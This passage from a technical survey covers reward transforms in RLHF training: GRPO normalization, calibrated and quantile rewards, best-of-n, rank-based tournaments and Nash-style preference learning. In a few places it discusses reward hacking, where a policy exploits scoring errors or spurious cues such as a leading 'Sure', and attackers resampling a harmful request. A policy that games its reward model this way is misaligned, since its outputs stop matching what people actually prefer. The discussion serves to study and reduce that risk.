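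When a non-linear transform follows baseline subtraction, the baseline b also sets where the curve bends. Different values of b then give different objectives, so the proof above no longer applies. A baseline that reduces noise well can be a poor reference level for a transform. Suppose the policy's average score rises to 8 points above the starting policy's, and consider a response 1 point better than the current average. If the reference is the starting policy's average, the sigmoid's slope at that response is 0.0001. If the reference is the current group mean, the slope is 0.20, the same as at the start of training. A reference that rises with the policy, like a moving clipping window, never flattens the reward for continued improvement.

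Developers can use both kinds of average if they first subtract a fixed reference score, then apply the transform, and finally subtract the mean of the transformed rewards as a baseline.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides the centered rewards of each group by the group's standard deviation. Consider two groups of four responses to different prompts, with rewards from a sigmoid transform:

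| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.970, 0.975, 0.980, 0.985 | 0.0056 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The gaps in the second group are 40 times smaller because all its responses score about 3.5 to 4.2 points above the reference, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The transform was supposed to keep the differences between these responses from having much effect on the policy, but after the division they count as much as those in the first group.

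Because GRPO's KL penalty is normally a separate term in the loss, the division makes the effective β 40 times smaller for the second group than for the first. The sigmoid's flat top then no longer limits how far the policy moves to gain a few thousandths of reward.

Raw rewards have a similar problem. If two responses differ by 0.02 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 50.5% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages 1 and −1, the same as if they differed by 5 points. Strictly increasing transforms of the reward therefore don't change the advantages in groups of two.

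For rewards of 0 or 1, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, we can calculate how much dividing by the standard deviation favors some prompts over others. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). In very large groups, the division therefore multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p), so the policy maximizes that function instead of p. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 then counts about four times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

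Small groups limit this effect, because most groups for a very easy or very hard problem contain only successes or only failures and produce no update. The table shows the average weight on the gradient of p. The weight for a success rate of 10% is the same as for 90%, and the weight for 1% is the same as for 99%.

| Success rate | Groups of 5 | Groups of 16 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
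| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.1 |

Discarding groups with equal rewards also changes the mix of prompts that a model trains on. Raj and colleagues trained a language model with two kinds of reward. For 70% of prompts the reward came from a judge's comparisons, and for 30% it came from a check for the correct answer. The judge always ranked one response above another, so its groups always had unequal rewards. Among the checked prompts, 35–49% of groups were all right or all wrong, and the training code replaced them with other groups. As a result, the policy trained on about 80% judged prompts and 20% checked prompts.

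The division does help by counteracting the slow training that Razin and colleagues found at low reward variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) starts from the same finding and proposes adjusting the rewards to increase their variance. Under GRPO, multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same number has no effect, so an adjustment can help only by changing the relative gaps between them.

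### Ways to keep small differences small

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes that division. Ordinary GRPO also divides by response length, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes this division too. It kept accuracy about as high while making wrong answers shorter. The shorter answers probably come from the change in how length counts, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation.

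Raj and colleagues left out the division when they trained the judge, to avoid amplifying small differences in reward. In 78% of groups, all the judge's samples picked the same response as the better one, so their rewards differed only because some numerical ratings were more accurate than others. With division, rewards of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 would produce advantages as large as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The judge did well on benchmarks, but only a matching run with division could show whether leaving it out helped.

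Gnani.AI divided by the group's standard deviation when training the model it released. A later, unreleased version set a minimum of 0.05 for the divisor. A minimum works well with a bounded reward because the scale is known in advance. In the example with two sigmoid groups, a minimum of 0.05 would leave the first group's advantages unchanged and reduce the second group's to −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The later version also had different rewards and training data, so its results don't isolate the effect of the minimum.

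A third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes REINFORCE++ as a form of REINFORCE that adds a per-token KL term and PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities. In a batch made up of the two sigmoid groups, centering each group and then dividing by the batch's standard deviation of 0.158 would give advantages from −1.90 to 1.90 in the first group and from −0.047 to 0.047 in the second, so the saturated prompt would have little influence, as intended.

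Batch-level scaling preserves differences in reward scale between prompts but not between stages of training. Once the responses to every prompt score far above their references, the batch's standard deviation is small too, and dividing by it makes the updates large again. Whitening the advantages in PPO has the same effect. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the division enlarges it along with the small reward differences, so it can still hold the policy back. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, it becomes weaker relative to the reward term. Leaving out the division or setting a minimum for the divisor avoids this.

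### PAR with GRPO

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with GRPO on UltraFeedback Binarized, using groups of five responses. They compared the raw score, two linear transforms (min-max scaling and whitening), and PAR. The linear transforms made no noticeable difference to the proxy reward, which follows from the formula. Replacing every score r in a group with a · r + b, where a is positive, changes the mean μ to a · μ + b and the standard deviation s to a · s, so

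(a · r + b − (a · μ + b)) / (a · s) = (r − μ) / s

This fits the explanation that min-max scaling did well under PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, since GRPO's division cancels any change in scale.

PAR did slightly better than the raw score late in training. An example with five responses whose scores are half a point apart shows why the difference might be small. The table compares their advantages from raw scores with those from PAR (with one reference) at two levels above the reference.

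| Response | Raw score | PAR, leads of 3 to 5 points | PAR, leads of 8 to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.41 | −1.70 | −1.72 |
| Second lowest | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Second highest | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Highest | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

PAR still gives the highest response less credit than the raw score does, and it penalizes the lowest one more. But the advantages at leads of 8 to 10 points are almost the same as at 3 to 5, even though the reward differences are about 140 times smaller. Far above the reference, σ(z) is close to 1 − e^(−z), so adding a constant to every lead multiplies all the reward differences in the group by the same number. GRPO removes this factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The log-sigmoid is close to −e^(−z) in this region, so it would produce nearly the same advantages. GRPO therefore keeps the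 curve's effect within a group but removes the gradual shrinking of reward differences as scores rise.

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in these runs, even with the raw score. The win rate fell late in training, but so did the proxy reward. They attribute the lack of reward hacking to the absence of a critic that large rewards could mislead. The caption to their training curves also mentions a collapse, so training may not have been stable. Comparing PAR under GRPO with and without the division would show how much of PAR's benefit the division removes.

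## Rewarding rank or quantile instead of score

GRPO divides the scores within a group by their standard deviation, which removes their scale but preserves the relative gaps between them. A rank-based reward keeps only the order of the scores. A response's reward is its position among other responses to the same prompt, sampled from either the starting policy or the policy being trained.

### The calibrated reward

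The calibrated reward C(x, y) is the share of the starting policy's responses to prompt x that y outscores. Balashankar and colleagues estimate it by sampling K of those responses per prompt before training and scoring them. A response that outscores 83 of 100 samples, with no ties, gets a reward of 0.83. PAR makes the same comparisons but gives partial credit for close results, whereas here each comparison counts as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

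With K = 100, the standard error is 0.05 for a median response and 0.01 for one at the 99th percentile. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that this preparation took about 29% of their total training time. Their runs were long, equivalent to 80 passes through the prompts. With 10 passes, preparation would take 77% of the total by the same accounting.

If no two responses have the same score, the calibrated rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward model. For example, a calibrated reward below 0.3 means that a response is among the lowest-scoring 30%, which the starting policy produces 30% of the time. The optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence therefore depend only on β and on any further transform of C, so a developer can calculate both before training.

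Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change C. Calibration therefore removes each prompt's arbitrary offset and the scale of the reward model, and it also undoes any sigmoid or log-sigmoid a developer has already applied. It can't correct the order of the responses, so a bad response that scores above all the good ones still gets the highest reward.

The estimate also gives a maximum reward of 1 to any response that outscores all K samples, however large the margin. With 100 samples, about 1% of the starting policy's responses get this reward. If the developer reuses the same samples throughout training and lets β approach zero, the optimal policy draws only from those responses, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting policy then averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or 5.2 nats.

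### The link with best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the winner's calibrated reward is at most u if all n candidates are at or below u, which has a probability of uⁿ. The density of the winner's calibrated reward is the derivative, n · u^(n−1), while for a single draw the density is 1 everywhere. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of each response by

n · C(x, y)^(n−1)

This is why training on log C at β = 1/(n − 1) imitates best-of-n.

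The density also gives the win rate of best-of-n against the starting policy, n/(n + 1), and its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-4 wins 80.0% of comparisons at 0.64 nats. Using C as the reward with 1/β = 5 wins 80.7% at 0.65 nats, and adjusting β to match best-of-4's KL divergence gives 80.4%. The advantage disappears as n grows, and at n = 100 both methods win 99.0% at 3.6 nats.

Log C has a slightly lower win rate than C but avoids the worst responses much more reliably. With C and 1/β = 5, the optimal policy gives one of the starting policy's worst 1% of responses about once in 2,900 draws. Best-of-4 gives one only if all four candidates are that bad, which happens once in 100 million draws.

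Best-of-n requires n samples for every request. BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n, all from 2024, train a policy to imitate best-of-n so that one sample is enough. Balashankar and colleagues compared PPO training on C with BOND and BoNBoN. Training on C gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about the same one on summaries of Reddit posts. Because the optimal policies are so similar, most of the difference probably comes from how closely each method approaches its optimum.

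### Training for best-of-4 and for repeated attacks

A developer may also keep using best-of-n after training. In that case, *InfAlign*, a framework from Balashankar and colleagues, measures how often the best of n responses from the trained policy beats the best of n from the starting policy. They prove that there is always a transformed reward that leads to the policy with the best trade-off between this win rate and KL divergence. For best-of-n, the transform depends only on C. They calibrate the reward, transform it, and then train with PPO.

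The right transform for best-of-4 is much steeper at the top. Suppose training slightly improves a response whose calibrated reward is u. The improvement matters only if the other three candidates score lower, which has a probability of u³ at the start of training. It also has to lift the response past the best of the starting policy's four, whose density at u is 4u³. Any of the four candidates could be the improved one, so the slope of the ideal reward is

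4 · u³ · 4u³ = 16u⁶

Raising a response from the 90th percentile to the top is therefore worth about 26 times as much as raising one from the 50th to the 60th. The ideal curve changes as the policy improves. Balashankar and colleagues calculated its final shape by iteration and found that exp(10C) does almost as well.

An attacker may send the same harmful request many times and use the worst answer. To defend against four attempts, a developer wants the worst of the trained policy's four responses to be as good as possible. The slope at the start is then 16(1 − u)⁶, which is largest at the lowest u, and −exp(−10C) is close to ideal.

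The table shows win rates calculated with Balashankar and colleagues' formulas, with β set for each reward to give a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. Both policies use the same number of samples and the same selection rule.

| Reward | One response each | Best of 4 each | Worst of 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| log C | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| exp(10C) | 74% | 90% | 70% |
| −exp(−10C) | 77% | 72% | 97% |

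The case for diminishing returns is therefore strong if one bad answer can do harm, but weak if a selection step will keep only the best of several candidates. A policy trained for best-of-4 is a poor choice for single responses and an even worse one if attackers can try repeatedly.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM-2 S as both policy and reward model, and the larger PaLM-2 M as judge. Compared with the best competing method, exp(10C) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries. On harmlessness, −exp(−10C) raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%. The judge was trained on the same kinds of comparisons as the reward model and agreed with human preferences 76–78% of the time, so it may have missed some reward hacking.

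Reward hacking is a particular concern with convex transforms. With exp(10C), the policy in the table draws 12% of its responses from the starting policy's top 1%, and best-of-4 selection raises this to 41%. With log C, the corresponding shares are 4% and 15%. In the earlier mixed-error example, more than a third of the responses in the top 1% have large scoring errors. A developer who uses a convex transform therefore needs a reward model that is accurate on the highest-scoring responses.

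Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data and a refusal phrase in the harmlessness data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response instead, and the calibrated models kept more of their accuracy. Exact calibration can't explain this, because it never changes which of two responses scores higher. The improvement must come from how they estimated or learned the calibrated scores. They did not train a policy in this test, so it isn't direct evidence that a policy would exploit calibrated rewards less.

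### Computing the normalizing constant

Knowing the distribution of C in advance also makes it possible to compute Z(x), the sum over all responses in the formula for the optimal policy. Direct preference optimization avoids Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that it cancels. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), calculate it instead. Since C spreads evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy,

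Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du = β · (e^(1/β) − 1), with u running from 0 to 1

This is the same number for every prompt. QRPO can therefore train on one response at a time by minimizing

(C(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)))²

At β = 0.1, the normalizing constant Z is about 2,200. A response at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely as under the starting policy, and a median one should fall to 7% of its original probability. Only responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely.

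With raw scores, a developer would have to estimate Z(x) from samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that this would take around 10⁴⁰ samples if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1. Responses about 10 standard deviations above average contribute most of the sum, and a sample will almost never include one. Estimating a quantile is much easier, and Matrenok and colleagues used only 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference, the estimated reward is either 0 or 1, but it is right on average, and fitting by squared error recovers averages.

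Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with direct preference optimization, SimPO and REBEL, which all learn from pairs of responses. They trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two base models and two training datasets.

| Model and data | QRPO | Direct preference optimization | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
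| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO did best with Llama but had little or no lead over SimPO with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases passed, QRPO raised the average reward from 20.9% to 32.7%, and direct preference optimization raised it to 30.2%.

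QRPO also showed less bias toward long responses than direct preference optimization and SimPO did. REBEL, which fits differences between raw scores, showed little bias too, so the quantiles probably aren't the reason. QRPO and REBEL both use the reward model's scores directly instead of turning them into preferences.

Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO's optimal policy as approximately best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. That value is exact when the reward is log C, but n = 1/β − 1 is closer when the reward is C itself. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for C wins 90.0% of comparisons against the reference policy at a KL divergence of 1.30 nats, almost the same as best-of-9. In preliminary tests, QRPO gave slightly worse results with log C than with C.

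### Ranks within a group

A developer can also rank the responses in a GRPO group against each other, instead of comparing each one with samples from the starting policy. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. The best of N responses gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between. GRPO then normalizes these rewards as usual. In a group of four, the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

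Rewarding rank limits the influence of extreme scores. If the raw scores are 1, 2, 3 and 100, GRPO's advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the policy hardly learns which of the first three responses is best. With ranks, the advantages are evenly spaced, so the policy learns the differences among those three as well. But if the score of 100 is an error, that response still gets the largest advantage.

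Unlike the calibrated reward, group ranks also keep rewarding further gains however much the policy improves, as a moving clipping window does. Each response is ranked against others from the current policy, so the average rank reward is always 0.5.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that scores for single responses become mostly noise late in training. In one example, a language model judge scored all the responses in a group between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When it scored them again, each response's score changed by about as much as the scores differed across the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns this noise into full-sized advantages. They propose having the judge compare two responses at a time instead.

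Comparing every pair of N responses takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so the researchers tested tournaments that need fewer. The version they chose starts by comparing each response with the policy's greedy response. The resulting provisional order seeds a knockout tournament so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. The table shows the number of comparisons for a group of eight responses and the trained policy's average win rate on travel planning against stronger models' answers. The starting policy's win rate was 16.4%.

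| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against the greedy response only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Each comparison needs two calls to the judge because Zhang, Chen and colleagues present every pair in both orders. The benchmark has 250 tasks, so the sampling error on each win rate is about 3 percentage points. The results suggest that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as comparing every pair, but they don't establish the ranking of the formats in between.

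In the main comparison, the seeded knockout reached 41.8% on the same benchmark, while GRPO with individually scored responses reached 16.4%. Ranking may not explain the whole gap, because the tournament judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the GRPO baseline read only the final answer.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has the judge choose winners from small groups instead of pairs. It shuffles the responses, splits them into groups, and advances a fixed number from each group until few enough remain. It repeats the tournament several times with new groups and combines the results into rewards. For example, eight responses in groups of four, with two winners per group, require two judge calls in the first round and one in the second. Repeating the tournament makes a response's reward depend less on which responses it is grouped with, but each repeat adds calls.

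*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the amount of judging by keeping an ordered list of earlier responses for each prompt, starting with four. The judge places each new response on this list with a single call, and only responses that fall into the same gap need a further ranking against each other. The final order gives evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. The list gains entries when responses fall outside its range or cluster in one gap, and loses entries that no longer help to separate responses.

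The experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for four epochs, with groups of eight responses. It used 36,900 judge calls for 4,000 groups, or about nine per group. Scoring each response separately would take eight calls per group, and comparing every pair once would take 28. The judge also has to read the stored responses on each call, which adds to the compute.

*RankBuffer* reports an average score of 57.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best method that scored responses separately. Its method nearly matched the best competing ranking method while using less than half as many judge tokens. The same language model judged the responses in training and in all four benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be specific to that model's preferences. Updating the list during training raised the average by 2.3 points when the initial responses came from a public dataset, but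 lowered it by 1.2 points when they came from the policy itself.

### What the order leaves out

Suppose the scores for two prompts are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. A response one standard deviation above average has a calibrated reward of 0.84 for both prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer it to an average response 88% of the time for the first prompt but only 51% for the second. Training on C moves the policy equally far on both, even though the second change is hardly worth making.

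Group ranks have the same weakness. If four responses are equally good and the judge has to put them in order, one of them still gets an advantage of −1.34. The order is random, so the updates cancel out over many groups, but they add noise. A systematic preference, such as for longer answers, would not cancel out. Ranking therefore improves on noisy scores only if the judge is better at comparing responses than at scoring them. Allowing ties or giving partial credit for narrow wins would help.

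Calibration also removes large differences in score. If the worst 1% of responses are dangerous and the next 1% are dull, their calibrated rewards differ by only 0.01 on average. At β = 0.2, this multiplies the odds of a dull response over a dangerous one by 1.05. The logarithm of C separates them more, but it still depends only on how rare the responses are, not on how much harm they would do.

### Best-of-n judged by win rate

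Whether losing this information matters depends on how a developer measures success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyzes best-of-n by its true win rate, meaning the win rate when the true order of quality decides every comparison. It defines the error, ε, as the share of random pairs from the starting policy that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with a mistaken tie counting half. Stretching the scores changes neither this error nor the calibrated reward.

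Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as before. Mistakes in its comparisons with the starting policy can therefore become at most n times as common, and its true win rate is at least

n/(n + 1) − n · ε

With ε = 1%, this guarantee is 76% for n = 4, 81% for n = 9 and 48% for n = 50, so adding candidates raises it at first and then lowers it. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any method that only samples responses and scores them. This is a worst-case result. If the reward model gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, the guarantee is below the 50% that the starting policy achieves without selection.

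They also propose a variant that is safe with any number of candidates. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. As N grows, this approaches the starting policy restricted to its top 1/M of responses. A hard ceiling on the reward produces the same policy when β is very small. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the starting policy, so the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε. At ε = 1% and M = 7, this limit is 86%, and drawing more candidates no longer makes the guarantee worse.

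The conclusion changes if success means high average quality instead of a high win rate. A win rate counts a disastrous response as one lost comparison, the same as a response slightly worse than its rival. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, point out that best-of-n can win n/(n + 1) of comparisons according to the reward model while losing more true reward as n grows. In the worst case, the loss grows roughly in proportion to √n times the typical scoring error, so going from 4 candidates to 100 could make it five times as large.

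## Rewarding the probability of being preferred

The calibrated reward counts how many of the starting policy's responses score lower than a given response, so it still depends on a model that scores each response separately. Developers can instead use a pairwise model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and returns the probability that people would prefer the first. This probability can serve as the reward, but it depends on the other response, so developers have to choose which response to compare against. They also have to decide how to convert the model's judgement into a numerical reward.

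### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′. A pairwise model only has to satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so for ten responses to a prompt it can give 45 unrelated probabilities, one for each pair. With a scorer, nine independent score differences determine all 45 probabilities.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people prefer A to C equal the odds that they prefer A to B multiplied by the odds that they prefer B to C. If people prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and B to C two thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case. The model then predicts that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

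People's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose someone asks how to take up running, and response A is a short plan, B a detailed plan and C a few words of encouragement. If a third of people rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

| Comparison | Share of votes | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
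|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives such cycles as the reason some theorists have stopped modelling preferences with scores.

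Munos, Valko and colleagues point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that fitted scores also depend on which pairs developers collect. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the scores fit those votes perfectly but predict that A would win 80% of votes against C, when the true share is 33%. If annotators compare only B with C and C with A, the scores rank B highest. A pairwise model with enough data avoids this problem because it learns each probability directly, though it can still be wrong about unfamiliar pairs.

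*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which gives each response a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the preference between two responses from their embeddings. With one number per response, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Two numbers per response are enough to represent a cycle. For example, the two numbers can define an arrow, and the log-odds that the first response beats the second can be the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three equally long arrows 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, and a length of 0.89 gives the 67% in the table. In a test with the small language model Gemma-2B-it, the general preference model captured cyclic preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could not represent.

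Preference cycles may be rare in practice. The AI company Reflection asked annotators to rate responses on nine attributes, such as coverage and tone, while developing its open-weight language model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a single quality factor dominated the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, which suggests that one score per response would lose little information. But Reflection made its preference labels by averaging the judgments of the three annotators out of five who agreed most, which discards much of the disagreement that could produce a cycle.

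### The choice of opponent

The reward for a response y is P(y ≻ y′), the probability that y is preferred to an opponent y′, averaged over opponents. The opponents can be a fixed response, samples from the starting policy, or samples from the policy being trained.

Reflection compared the policy's responses to each prompt with an anchor, a fixed response written by another language model. It checked candidate anchors for factual errors and outdated information, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. When the anchors were too easy to beat, the reward was already saturated at the start of training. With anchors from mid-sized models, it was saturated by the end. If each response has a 98% chance of beating the anchor and the judge returns only a win or a loss, there is an 85% chance that all eight responses in a GRPO group win, in which case the policy learns nothing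 from the prompt. An anchor that is far too good has the same effect, because every response loses.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' preference-based objective and PAR, which computes the probability from scores, usually use the starting policy as the opponent. The policy and its opponent are evenly matched at first, with an average reward of 50%, but the reward later saturates, as it does with an anchor.

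A fixed opponent is also a problem when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the starting policy answers the question about running with A 90% of the time and with B and C 5% each. C usually beats A, so its reward is 0.64, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.36 for B. With a small β, the policy ends up always giving C, although two thirds of people prefer B to C.

If the opponent is the current policy, B's reward rises as C becomes more common. As with group ranks, the average reward stays at 50% no matter how good the policy becomes, which weakens the protection against reward hacking.

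A case without cycles shows how much. Assume that the judge ranks all responses in a strict order and the higher one always wins. Against the starting policy, the reward is then the calibrated reward. Against the current policy, it is the share of the current policy's responses that a response beats, and training settles when the policy is optimal against itself. The response at quantile q of that policy lies at quantile

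(1 − e^(−q/β)) / (1 − e^(−1/β))

of the starting policy. The table compares the two optimal policies at β = 0.1.

| | Opponent: starting policy | Opponent: current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting policy | 90% | 90% |
| KL divergence | 1.3 nats | 2.7 nats |
| Draws from the starting policy's top 1% | 10% | 54% |
| Draws from its bottom half | 0.7% | 7% |

The policy trained against itself moves twice as far from the starting policy as the other does, but doesn't beat the starting policy more often. It would win 71% of its comparisons with the other policy, but only if the judge ranks responses correctly. Improving a response from the 99th percentile to the top adds 0.01 to its reward against the starting policy and 0.54 against the current one. Training against the current policy therefore strongly favors the responses the judge ranks highest, including any it ranks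 there by mistake. Poor responses survive because middling and terrible ones both lose nearly every comparison with the current policy, so their rewards differ little.

### Finding a policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies. They look for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

π\* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

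This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by switching to another policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every rival. For the question about running, it gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave C.

Munos and colleagues argue that this serves a divided population better. In their example, the preferences of three groups of people form a cycle like the one above. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, one response gets a slightly higher fitted score, and RLHF without a KL penalty always gives that response, while the equilibrium barely changes. A KL penalty weakens this contrast. If the smallest group makes up 30.3% of the population and the other two 34.8% each, the highest and lowest scores differ by only about 0.06. At β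 = 0.1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities for the three responses ends with 44%, 32% and 24%.

In the full method, each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. The algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps with a step size η:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π0(y)^(ηβ)

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

Each update first pulls the current policy π_t slightly toward the starting policy, then uses the result as the opponent and raises the probability of responses that beat it. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, about 800 updates guarantee a divergence of at most 1 nat. The proof assumes exact updates to the probability of every response, which are infeasible for a language model.

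Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the same kind of equilibrium without the KL penalty. They prove that a single policy can find it by playing against itself:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · E[2P(y ≻ y′) − 1]), with y′ drawn from π_t

When preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep moving from A to C to B and back to A. The guarantee therefore covers the average of all the policies during training, whereas Nash-MD's covers the last one, as *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also notes. The difference matters for language models because storing many old policies and sampling from them takes a lot of memory and compute.

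Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on a choice between three options and on simulated robots, but not on language models. With cyclic preferences among the three options, self-play came very close to the equilibrium, while training on a reward model usually ended with a single option. When the preferences came from an underlying score, self-play learned about as fast as the reward-model method or faster. When they flipped some of the preference labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks. Their version of self-play used each label directly, while a reward model averages over many noisy labels.

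Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and varied the opponent used in training. The table shows how often PaLM 2 Large preferred each trained policy to the starting policy and to a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. For mixtures, the percentage is the weight on the starting policy.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting policy | Win rate against RLHF |
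|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting policy | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained against the starting policy beat it least often, likely because its reward saturated. Once a policy wins most comparisons, the remaining gain in reward is too small to justify more KL divergence. The comparison with RLHF is less informative because the RLHF policy learned from a separate reward model, whose quality may have differed from the pairwise model's, and because Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method. They say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is better.

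### From a judgement to a reward

Let p be the judge's probability that a response beats its opponent. If the judge is a scorer, using p as the reward gives the sigmoid transform, using log p gives the log-sigmoid, and using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives the centered score itself. A language model that compares two responses can also return a binary verdict or a graded one, such as "slightly better" or "much better".

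Under GRPO, the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within a group. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four responses. The responses in the weaker group beat their opponent with probabilities of 2%, 10%, 30% and 45%, and those in the stronger group with probabilities of 55%, 70%, 90% and 98%.

| Reward | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if p > 50%, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
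| p | −1.17, −0.70, 0.49, 1.38 | −1.38, −0.49, 0.70, 1.17 |
| log p | −1.54, −0.21, 0.71, 1.04 | −1.45, −0.38, 0.73, 1.10 |
| Log-odds | −1.49, −0.29, 0.66, 1.12 | −1.12, −0.66, 0.29, 1.49 |

The binary verdict gives the policy no learning signal in either group. The logarithm mainly penalizes the worst response, while the log-odds strongly favor the best response in the stronger group.

The game-based methods need p itself rather than log p, because their objective is an average of probabilities. Suppose a response always beats half its opponents and has a 1% chance against the rest. Its average p is 0.505, about the same as for a response with a 50% chance against every opponent. But its average log p is −2.30, compared with −0.69 for the other response. With the logarithm, training would avoid responses that some opponents almost always beat, even if their overall win rate is good.

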